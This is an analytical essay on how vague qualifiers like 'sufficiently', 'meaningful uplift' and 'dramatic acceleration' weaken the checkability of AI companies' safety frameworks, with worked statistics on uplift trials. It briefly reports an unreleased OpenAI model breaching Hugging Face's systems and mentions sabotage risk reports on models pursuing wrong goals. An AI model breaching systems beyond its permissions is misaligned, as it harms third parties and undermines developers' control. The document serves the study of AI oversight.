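# Making qualifier words like "meaningful" and "substantial" checkable in AI safety commitments

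## What a qualifier does in a promise, and what makes it checkable

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish commitments about how they will keep those models from causing disasters. Many of these commitments depend on a qualifier, a word such as "meaningful", "significant", "low" or "reasonable" that sets how much, how many, how likely or how hard. The choice of qualifier affects how much a company must do and whether outsiders can tell if it has kept its promise. In a typical example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to release its most capable models before it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm".

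An outsider can apply the last two words of that clause, "severe harm", because OpenAI defines them in a footnote as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had the same dollar figure but referred only to harm to "many individuals", so the later text is more precise. Readers could still argue over whether an attack that kills 1,500 people qualifies, but not over one that kills 10 people or 50,000.

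"Sufficiently" has no such footnote. OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing the risk means in practice. OpenAI mostly added a list of evidence it might consider, such as attacks by hired testers, bounties for people who get past a model's refusals, and records of how fast staff catch abuse. The company warns that the list is not a definitive checklist. It also commits to setting an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but publishes none. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the new text, called the resulting standard "super vague" and pointed out that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right test for any dangerous capability. That objection is sound, because the phrase states the goal but not how close to it the company has to get.

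The clause has since applied to a release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its new model, Astra, "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Readers could confirm that Astra had safeguards and that OpenAI made the statement before the release, but they had no way to work out what weaker safeguards would have made the statement false.

### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

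The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By the end of 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large developers to publish one and comply with it. Companies also revise them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

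Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which the company must act. They let the company respond to what a model could do before any harm has occurred. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. To decide a model's level, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set beforehand. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own leaders, then weighs the scores along with everything else it knows. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in cybersecurity. OpenAI restricted the model's network access, extended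 monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that fell short of the new security requirements.

A system card, or model card, is the document a company publishes about one model's tests, risks and safeguards. The framework contains the promise, and the card is often the main evidence an outsider has about whether the company kept it. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each area, its reasons for going ahead and, for models beyond the High level, information about the safeguards. It reserves the right to redact or summarize any of this to protect intellectual property or safety. OpenAI also published a shorter launch document for Astra, *Safety overview* (2026), which confirmed that the model had met the Critical threshold.

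### Why "sufficiently" has no edge

"Sufficient", like "tall" or "heavy", is a gradable word, meaning that things can have more or less of the quality it describes. To know whether such a word applies, a listener needs a scale, a comparison class, and a cutoff. For "tall", the scale is height. The comparison class might be six-year-olds or professional basketball players, and the same height can be tall for one group and short for the other. The cutoff is the point on the scale where the word starts to apply. Speakers almost never state the cutoff, because listeners can infer it well enough from context and can ask if they are unsure.

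"Sufficiently" works the same way, except that it depends on a purpose instead of a comparison class. Enough water for a pot of tea is not enough for crossing a desert. In OpenAI's clause, the scale is the risk of severe harm that remains once the safeguards are in place, and the purpose is release to the public. The cutoff could be a remaining risk of one in a thousand per year or one in a million, and the context doesn't settle which, because people who work on AI risk have no shared cutoff. In the March 2025 edition of its survey, METR noted that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, even though the frameworks exist to keep risk at that level.

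The ancient paradox of the heap shows why even an agreed setting would leave some cases open. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap still leaves a heap. If both premises are true, removing 9,999 grains one at a time leaves a heap of one grain. The reasoning is valid but the conclusion is absurd, so one of the premises has to be rejected. Rejecting the second means accepting that for some number *n*, *n* grains make a heap and *n* − 1 do not, and nobody can say what *n* is. Some philosophers hold that this sharp boundary exists but that we cannot know where it is. Others hold that in a middle range the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. On either view the word is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases that more measurement cannot settle. People who have counted every grain may still disagree about them.

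Safeguards can weaken gradually in the same way. Suppose a filter stops 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts to get help with a weapon, and everyone at a company accepts that as sufficient. A filter that stops 9,998 is hardly worse. A team with a launch date to meet can accept each small step and end up with a filter that nobody would have approved at the start. Still, a filter that stops nothing is not sufficient on any reading, and a company that released a Critical model with no safeguards would clearly have broken its promise. So a vague promise does bind a company, but only in clear cases, and a company under pressure will usually be dealing with borderline ones.

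Vagueness should be separated from other features of wording, such as ambiguity, because the repairs differ. A phrase is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to satisfy California and European law, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage or losses "arising from a single incident". The quoted words may limit only the property damage or losses, or the deaths as well. Sixty deaths in sixty separate poisonings would count on the first reading but not on the second. Both readings are precise, and a drafter could choose between them by moving a few words.

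General wording does not need fixing. OpenAI lets "any employee" raise concerns about violations of its framework. That phrase covers lawyers, cooks and research scientists, but there is seldom any doubt about who is included.

Open discretion is the hardest of these to fix by rewording. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators, when they are available and it is feasible, "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing". The condition is the company's own opinion. Even if "deeper testing" were perfectly defined, an outsider could not show that the company had broken its promise if it did not deem the testing warranted. The drafter would have to name an event that triggers the testing, or give the decision to someone else.

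### The six parts of a checkable term

A commitment is checkable if independent people with the same evidence would reach the same verdict on whether the company kept it. To reach that verdict, an outsider needs both access to the test results and clear wording about what those results should show.

Six things have to be settled before such people can be expected to agree: the quantity, the baseline (the situation without the model, or at an earlier date), the cutoff, the method of measurement, the date or period, and who judges. One of OpenAI's thresholds includes nearly all of them. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". The table shows this threshold beside the clause about sufficient safeguards.

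| Part | Critical self-improvement threshold | "Sufficiently minimize" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Calendar time needed for one generation of model improvement | Remaining risk of severe harm |
| Baseline | Equivalent progress in 2024 | None fixed; the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose |
| Cutoff | One fifth of the 2024 time, for example four weeks | None published |
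| Method of measurement | None stated; the step from the model o1 to the model o3 serves as an example of a generation | Examples of evidence, expressly not a complete list |
| Date or period | "Several months" | Before release for High, during development for Critical |
| Who judges | Safety Advisory Group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | The same |

The left-hand column is much better drafted. Describing four weeks as a fifth of the time implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024, and an outsider could begin to check that with a calendar and a list of OpenAI's models. The word "generation" is the weak spot, because the company names its own models and a reader who thinks a given step was too small to count has only one example to argue from. "Several" is also vague, but this matters less because two months and six months are not far apart. The same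 threshold can also be met by "a superhuman research-scientist agent", for which it gives no baseline, method or period.

Drafters most often leave out the method for checking a qualifier, and in AI safety that method is hard to supply. Nobody can let a catastrophe happen to measure it, so testers use a measurable proxy, such as a set of hacking exercises in place of real attacks. A proxy may give a firm answer in only one direction. OpenAI notes that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Two honest assessors with the same scores could therefore agree about a weak model and disagree about a strong one.

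A commitment can be checkable without containing a number. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. People could dispute whether an auditor was "qualified", but they could still check whether an outside audit took place. On that basis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accuses the company of having ignored the promise. The 2025 version replaced that promise with the discretionary wording about deployments that warrant deeper testing, which the same critique describes as "weaker but more honest".

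A commitment with a number in it is not necessarily strict. OpenAI now has two numerical definitions of the harm it guards against. The legal definition starts at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the voluntary one starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, which is at least 40 times higher for lives and at least 200 times higher for money. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The precision of the figures does not help readers decide whether they agree with that reasoning.

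A precise commitment can also be useless if it measures the wrong thing. A company might promise its strictest safeguards for every model with more than two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. An auditor could verify compliance quickly, but a smaller model with better training might be far more dangerous. The company could stay just under the threshold for years while its models gained all the capabilities the safeguards were meant to address.

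### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long distinguished between rules and standards, and drafters face that choice here. A rule's content is fixed in advance, as with a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive with due care, is given content when somebody applies it. A rule is often a bright line, a fixed cutoff that settles a case without further judgment. OpenAI's billion-dollar figure is a bright line. "Sufficiently minimize" is a standard, and the company gave it content for Astra when it decided that the model's safeguards were enough.

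Companies differ in whether they prefer quantitative or qualitative thresholds. METR found that xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds and defends them as offering "important flexibility" while the understanding of these risks is still immature. Its argument is a version of the general case for standards over rules, which is that standards take less work to write beforehand and go out of date more slowly. Regulators have begun to push for more precision. In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Union asks companies to define risk tiers that are "measurable".

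A standard can become more definite with use. When judges publish their reasons for finding one driver careless in fog and another careful, the next driver learns roughly what counts as careless. Outsiders need to see both kinds of decision to learn this. OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees may ask for a summary. The public gets the reasons for major releases, subject to redaction. An outsider therefore learns from Astra that OpenAI judged one set of safeguards sufficient. To find the cutoff, the outsider would also need to see a case in which OpenAI judged the safeguards insufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to publish one.

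## "Meaningful" and "significant" help to attackers

Even a model that explains school chemistry gives a would-be attacker some help, so companies promise to act once a model gives a certain amount of uplift. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than the same person could at the baseline. The qualifier sets the amount, and for biological weapons nearly every company has chosen one of three words.

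The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) compared the biological thresholds of six members of the industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six thresholds were versions of one idea, a model that significantly enables people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. The Forum reported that they all described the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that the meaning was still open. Developers had to judge for themselves how much uplift was acceptable, which made it hard to compare companies' safety benchmarks. The Forum suggested that agreeing on a definition might be useful.

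"All" was a slight overstatement, because the passage the Forum quotes from Meta contains none of the three words. It describes small groups of people with low or moderate skill who "can consistently execute" certain laboratory work. "Consistently" is vague too, but a tester can at least watch people try the work and count how often they succeed. To apply "meaningful uplift", the tester also has to estimate how those people would have done without the model and decide how big a difference matters.

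### Five wordings compared

The table shows the thresholds for people without specialist training as they stood in May 2025. Some cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

| Company | Who gets the help | What the help is for | How much help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A "non-subject matter expert" | Reliably producing and deploying a weapon | "Material uplift" | Other publicly available research or tools |
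| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | Causing a mass casualty event | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in ability | None stated |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled person, such as one with a science education | Developing and delivering a known threat | "Meaningful uplift" | Tools available now, including models that anyone can download |
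| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools of 2021 |

The companies' thresholds also differ in who receives the help and what it enables them to do. Amazon's non-expert could be a school-leaver or a physicist with a doctorate, and the same model might help one far more than the other. "Low-resourced" seems to describe money and equipment more than skill, so Google's phrase could cover an expert with little money and leave out a well-funded beginner. OpenAI's threshold covers only creating the threat, while Amazon's requires reliably producing and deploying it. A model that helped novices make a weapon but not release it could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Amazon's.

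Drafters could settle all of those points today by choosing their words more carefully. The amount of help is harder to settle, and the frameworks don't make clear how the words rank. Microsoft puts "some assistance" at its Medium level and "meaningful uplift" at High, so in its framework "meaningful" is more than "some". Google's threshold used "significantly" and "substantial" in one sentence, and a reader can't tell whether the second word means more than the first.

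Three of the companies have since changed their texts or added to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), its safety framework, now describes a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic clarified who these people are by giving undergraduate science degrees as an example. It also limited the threshold to weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and replaced "or deploying" with "and deploy", which, read literally, requires help with both stages. But the threshold no longer mentions the resources available in 2023, or the funding and year of preparation that the 2025 wording assumed the attacker had. A tester now has to guess the baseline, which makes the threshold harder to check in one important respect.

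In April, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels for "significant" risks, a tier below its Critical Capability Levels for "severe" ones. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, the two levels for these weapons are very similar. Both concern models that could enable attackers with low to medium resources to pose a "material risk", and they differ in whether the harm would be significant or severe. To tell which level a model has reached, a reader needs to know where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. In July, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026) that no model had reached the critical level, citing the evaluations that Google runs during development.

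OpenAI kept its phrase and added examples. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written for California and European law, repeats the 2025 threshold word for word as the second of three tiers, above "minor uplift". A model in the first tier might troubleshoot common failures and give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. A model in the second tier gives help similar to talking with an expert, which a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet, and "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". The examples narrow the range of reasonable readings, but two assessors could watch a model fix a novice's failed procedure and still disagree about whether its troubleshooting belonged in the first tier or the second.

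OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework, and outside organisations are to take part, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the phrase may not remain in the next version.

### What the help is measured against

Uplift is measured against a baseline, so its size depends on both the baseline and the model. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic's 2025 wording used the online resources available in 2023, when the public could use GPT-4. A model will usually show more uplift against the 2021 baseline than the 2023 one, even if the same people do the same tasks. Amazon and Microsoft compare the model with the tools available when they test it, so their baseline moves forward every year.

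A moving baseline can hide a rising danger, which the Frontier Model Forum called a "shifting goalpost" problem. Suppose that an attacker with today's tools has a 2 percent chance of completing some dangerous task, and that each year's best new model multiplies that chance by 1.4. A company that defines "meaningful" as a doubling over the tools already available when each model is released will never act, because each model raises the chance by only 40 percent. After five years the chance is 2 × 1.4⁵, or about 10.8 percent, more than five times the original. If the company had kept today's tools as its baseline, the third model would have met its definition, since 1.4³ is about 2.7.

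Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. The Forum thought they might be too inflexible to last, because the risks from everything else in the world change too. By late 2026, many models may easily beat the tools of 2021, and a company can't use a threshold that all of them cross to decide which release deserves extra caution. Testers also find it hard to recreate past conditions. They can take chatbots away from a control group, but participants keep what they have already learned from chatbots, and search engines now show AI-written answers above their results.

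Comparing a new model with the tools available in a fixed year shows how far the total danger has risen, while comparing it with current tools shows how much one more release adds. A company could report both figures from a single trial by including two control groups, one with older tools and one with current ones.

Some companies also use their competitors as a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to this idea, explicitly or implicitly. These were the same six companies that the Forum had compared. Such a clause may let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones, on the theory that attackers will use the competitor's model anyway.

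OpenAI attached the most conditions to relaxing its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that the other model has reached High or Critical without comparable safeguards, judge that weakening its own safeguards would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. An outsider could check whether OpenAI announced the change. But the main condition depends on the word "meaningfully", so OpenAI relies on undefined amounts to decide both when safeguards are necessary and when it can relax them.

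Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgments well. Companies have trouble assessing their own models and know much less about a competitor's, especially any safeguards the competitor keeps secret. Even with perfect information, total risk would stay the same only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it, and gained no extra advantage from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice, the argument is weaker still, because the harm grows with the number of people who use unsafe models.

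The brief also describes two ways safety standards could fall across the industry. In a "race to the bottom", one careless company sets the standard and the others quickly follow. In the "boiling frog" version, each company accepts an increase in risk that really is small, and the increases add up without anyone noticing. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor offers some protection against the race, although a company can keep that promise by staying only slightly above the weakest developer. The promise does little to prevent the slow accumulation of risk. Both arguments are about incentives and are based on what the policies permit, not on cases where a company used its clause. Within that limit they are persuasive, since companies in few other industries could defend a weaker safety measure by pointing to a more dangerous competitor, as in the brief's example of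 an airline trying this with a regulator.

The clauses have changed since the brief appeared. Google now says that when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, among other factors. It adds that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Anthropic still allows itself to argue from what competitors are doing, but with conditions. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own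 contribution is limited. This directly addresses the danger that comparison with a moving baseline hides, although it too depends on the word "significant".

### Measuring uplift in a trial

An uplift trial works much like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers described in the threshold, for example science graduates who have never worked in a laboratory, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group gets the baseline tools, usually the internet. The other group gets the same tools and the model, often in a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so that the trial measures the model's capabilities rather than its safeguards. Both groups attempt the same tasks in the same amount of time. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Because the groups were assigned at random, a large enough gap between their scores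 is evidence that the model caused it.

The tasks are proxies, such as writing a plan or doing harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Researchers have to keep the groups fairly small because each participant may need days or weeks of supervision.

Small groups cause trouble for any company that wants to put a number on "meaningful". Take an invented trial with 40 people. In the control group 5 of 20 succeed, and in the model group 10 of 20 do. The success rate has gone from 25 to 50 percent, a ratio of 2. But luck could easily have moved a few people from one column to the other. Statisticians express this with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 such trials. For a ratio, the usual method works with logarithms:

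- The standard error of the log ratio is √(1/10 − 1/20 + 1/5 − 1/20) = √0.2, or about 0.447.
- The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a range from −0.183 to 1.570.
- Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio between about 0.8 and 4.8.

At the low end of the interval, the model makes people slightly less likely to succeed at the task, and at the high end it makes them almost five times as likely. If the company had defined "meaningful" as a doubling or a tripling of the success rate, this trial couldn't show whether the model had reached that threshold. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 1.5 to 2.6, which would rule out a tripling but not show whether the model had at least doubled the rate.

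A numerical cutoff therefore needs a rule for uncertain results. One company might add safeguards unless the whole interval lies below 2, and another might add them only if the whole interval lies above 2. Given the 40-person trial's results, the first would add safeguards and the second would release the model without them, although both could truthfully describe their cutoff as a doubling.

"Significant" has another problem, which is that it is also a technical term in statistics. A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to arise by chance when the model makes no difference. The doubling in the 40-person trial isn't significant in this sense, since the interval includes 1. In a trial with 20,000 people in each group, a rise from 25 to 26 percent would be statistically significant, but hardly anyone would call it significant help. Statistical significance depends heavily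 on the size of the trial, so a company that writes "significantly assist" should say that it means practical importance.

It also matters whether the cutoff is a ratio or an absolute difference, because the two can rank models differently. A model that raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 triples it but adds only 2 successes per 1,000 attempts. A model that raises the chance from 40 to 80 percent only doubles it but adds 400 successes per 1,000 attempts. Ratios are also limited by the starting rate, since people who already succeed half the time can at most double their success rate. A careful drafter would state both measures, or at least give the control group's success rate next to the ratio.

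Anthropic has published numbers for its own threshold in a system card, but not in its framework. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the others also had one of the models with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25 percent, give or take 13 points. Participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, give or take 11 points, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, give or take 13 points. Anthropic calculated a 2.53-fold uplift from Opus 4.

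Anthropic's analysis had put significant additional risk at an uplift of 5 or more, and acceptable risk at 2.8 or less. Opus 4 scored below 2.8, but so close to it that Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and released it with stricter safeguards. Publishing two cutoffs with a gap between them was an advance, because outsiders could compare the result with a number and see that the company had acted cautiously.

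They could also see how much the ratio depended on the control group's average. If the true average was anywhere within the stated margin of 12 to 38 percent, the ratio for Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 5.3 down to 1.7, even before allowing for uncertainty in the model group's score. With a control average of 25 percent, a group of perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4, so the measure could not have reached 5 however dangerous the model was. The ratio also compares marks on a rubric, and a plan that earns two and a half times the marks isn't necessarily two and a half times as likely to work.

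*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a preregistered 2026 study by the research group Active Site, tested novices on hands-on laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI models while they attempted a series of laboratory tasks between June and August 2025. The main measure was how many people completed the core of the whole sequence. The group with AI models did no better, with four people (5.2 percent) finishing, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

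Because so few people succeeded, the trial's estimate for the full sequence is less precise than its size suggests. The method used for the invented trial gives a ratio between about 0.2 and 2.8, so the models could have greatly reduced people's chances of completing the sequence or more than doubled them. Results for single tasks were more informative. The model group did better on four of the five, and in the best case 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models had not substantially increased completion of the complex work but might have given a modest benefit. The result applies to the models of mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

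The two trials suggest that the choice of proxy can matter a lot. Participants showed large uplift on written plans and little or none in the laboratory, although the models and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. The Frontier Model Forum had warned that information alone may not be enough to produce a weapon, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials. It advised companies to combine several kinds of evidence, but acknowledged that nobody yet knows which combination shows that a model has reached a threshold. Two companies could therefore get the same results from the same trials and reach opposite verdicts, if one gave more weight to the plans and the other to the laboratory work.

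### Replacing an expert

In May 2026 Anthropic tried another approach for its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. A year earlier, a model met that threshold if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Under the new version, a model meets it if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is currently the main obstacle to such weapons. This means that a well-resourced team could use the model to take a weapon from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic explained in one line of the changelog that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

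Footnotes give content to the looser words:

| Words in the threshold | Anthropic's footnote |
|---|---|
| "Well-resourced team" | For example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes |
| "Small number" of specialists | For example, hundreds |
| "Otherwise" | For example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| "Potential for catastrophic harm" | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |

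This is a better way to draft a threshold because the standard is the contribution of a particular kind of person, so nobody has to decide how much uplift counts as substantial. The footnotes also specify the attacker and the baseline, two of the parts that differed widely between companies in 2025. Three of the four are only examples, so an assessor could still argue about a team with half a million dollars or a field with two thousand leading specialists. But the assessor would have a stated example to compare against, and most real cases would probably not be borderline.

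The new wording could be tested with its own trial, although Anthropic doesn't prescribe one. Researchers could give one set of teams the model and another set a specialist, and have all of them work on harmless stand-ins for each stage. A third set with neither would show whether the tasks needed an expert. Before starting, Anthropic would publish how far the model teams could fall behind the specialist teams and still count as having matched them. An outside assessor with the results could then check the company's verdict. Recruitment would be difficult, because a trial needs dozens of teams and the world may have only a few hundred suitable specialists. Anthropic could reduce the number of specialists needed by having them grade the teams' work instead of joining the teams, but they would then be judging whether the model's help was as good as their own.

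Replacing an expert is also a demanding test. A model that made a team's work much faster would not cross the threshold as written if the team still needed a specialist for one stage. Whether the threshold comes too late depends on how soon another tool or a less eminent scientist could fill that gap.

The rest of the policy still uses the older kind of qualifier. For known weapons, the threshold is still a model that can "significantly help" people with basic training. In the row for novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. An assessor could therefore use the footnotes to decide that a model had crossed the threshold, but would then have to judge the safeguards by a word Anthropic has not defined.

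## "Dramatic acceleration" of AI research

Companies also promise to act when AI starts to speed up AI research itself. They fear a feedback loop in which each model helps its developers build a stronger one sooner, until new abilities arrive faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic's threshold for this danger depends on the phrase "dramatic acceleration", which the company defined four ways between March 2025 and July 2026.

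### From 35-fold growth to a sabotage report

The threshold dates from version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024. According to the changelog, it covered systems that can "significantly advance AI development". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split it into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

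Effective scaling is growth in the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. If a new technique gets the same result from a third of the computation, that counts as a threefold increase. Anthropic estimated that this adjusted total grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, the product of 4.2 for extra computation, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms, and 3 for improvements made after the main training. Acceleration counted as dramatic if two years' worth of this growth happened in one year, which is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

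This definition had a number and a fixed baseline, but the number was uncertain. Anthropic called the last of the three factors an "informal estimate", and squaring the total magnifies any error in that estimate. If the true factor was 2, the threshold should have been about 550-fold, and if it was 4, about 2,200-fold. Read literally, the definition also counted growth in the world's most capable model whatever the cause, so a rival could have triggered a threshold meant for AI that does research just by buying enough chips.

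The lower level was hard to apply in practice, even though "fully automate" seems to leave no question of degree. In a February 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because an entry-level researcher's job isn't a fixed list of tasks, people could still disagree about whether a model that passed every short test could do the job for a year.

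Anthropic decided not to rely on that verdict alone. If the model had crossed the lower threshold, the company would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and in February it published the one for Opus 4.6. This is a sensible way to handle a borderline case. The company does roughly what the threshold would require, so less depends on whether the model has crossed it, and an outsider can at least check that the report exists. But a report takes little work, and a company would be much slower to halt its research as a precaution.

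### What has to double

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the lower level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the remaining threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The acceleration now had to come from a model, so a rival's chip purchases no longer counted. But Anthropic had removed the 35-fold estimate, and "AI progress" could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done.

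Doubling the speed at which researchers work can speed up a project by much less. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of human work and six of waiting for computers to finish experiments. If the researchers worked twice as fast, the project would take eight weeks, a 25 percent gain in speed. Even if they worked instantly, it would take six weeks, which is less than double the original pace.

In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first reading, "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". In a footnote, Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic described the revision as mostly a clarification, but it ruled out the reading under which a model would have reached the threshold sooner.

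The footnote also gives an example in which developers normally triple both their computation and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling that rate means fitting two years' growth, 9 × 9 = 81-fold, into one. Simply doubling the 9 would give 18-fold growth, which is only about 1.3 times the normal rate, since log 18 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.3. The threshold is also more demanding than "double" suggests if AI speeds up only the algorithms. Computation would still grow threefold, so algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is normally three years' progress.

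Version 3.1 also changed the baseline from the 2018–2024 rate of progress to the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". A new difficulty is that AI could double the rate relative to this baseline without an observer seeing any acceleration. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut growth to 3-fold a year, but AI tools kept it at the usual 9-fold. Since 9-fold growth equals two successive 3-fold increases, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

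Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, makes clear that such a year does not count. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate that the company has seen without significant AI contributions, over at least three model generations. If that record is 9-fold a year, the threshold is 81-fold, which is two years of progress at the record rate in one year. Anthropic reasons that AI's contribution may only offset other factors that slow progress, leaving the trend unchanged, and it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement.

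This wording is better because an outsider can check a past rate more easily than an imagined one. But the two forces may not stay balanced. If the chip shortage ended, growth could jump when AI was already doing much of the research, and Anthropic would have had less warning than under version 3.1. The company concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

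### The judgments that remain

A model also meets the current threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of 5. An assessor has to interpret several phrases to decide whether a model causes dramatic acceleration without full replacement.

| Words in version 3.4 | What the assessor has to decide |
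|---|---|
| "Observe or expect" | How firm a forecast must be before it counts |
| "Aggregate capabilities" | Which tests to combine, and how |
| "The rate we'd expect" | How fast progress would have been without AI's help |
| "Significant AI contributions" | Which past years are free enough of AI's help to serve as a baseline |
| "Plausible" | How likely it must be that automation caused the doubling |
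| "Substantially attributable" | How much of the doubling automation must explain |
| "Seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" | Whether the trend will feed on itself |

Some of this looseness favours caution. Because a plausible link to automation is enough, Anthropic can't avoid the threshold just by pointing out that nobody has proved the cause. But "seems likely" in the last phrase is easier to dispute than the wording in version 3.1, which only required that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration.

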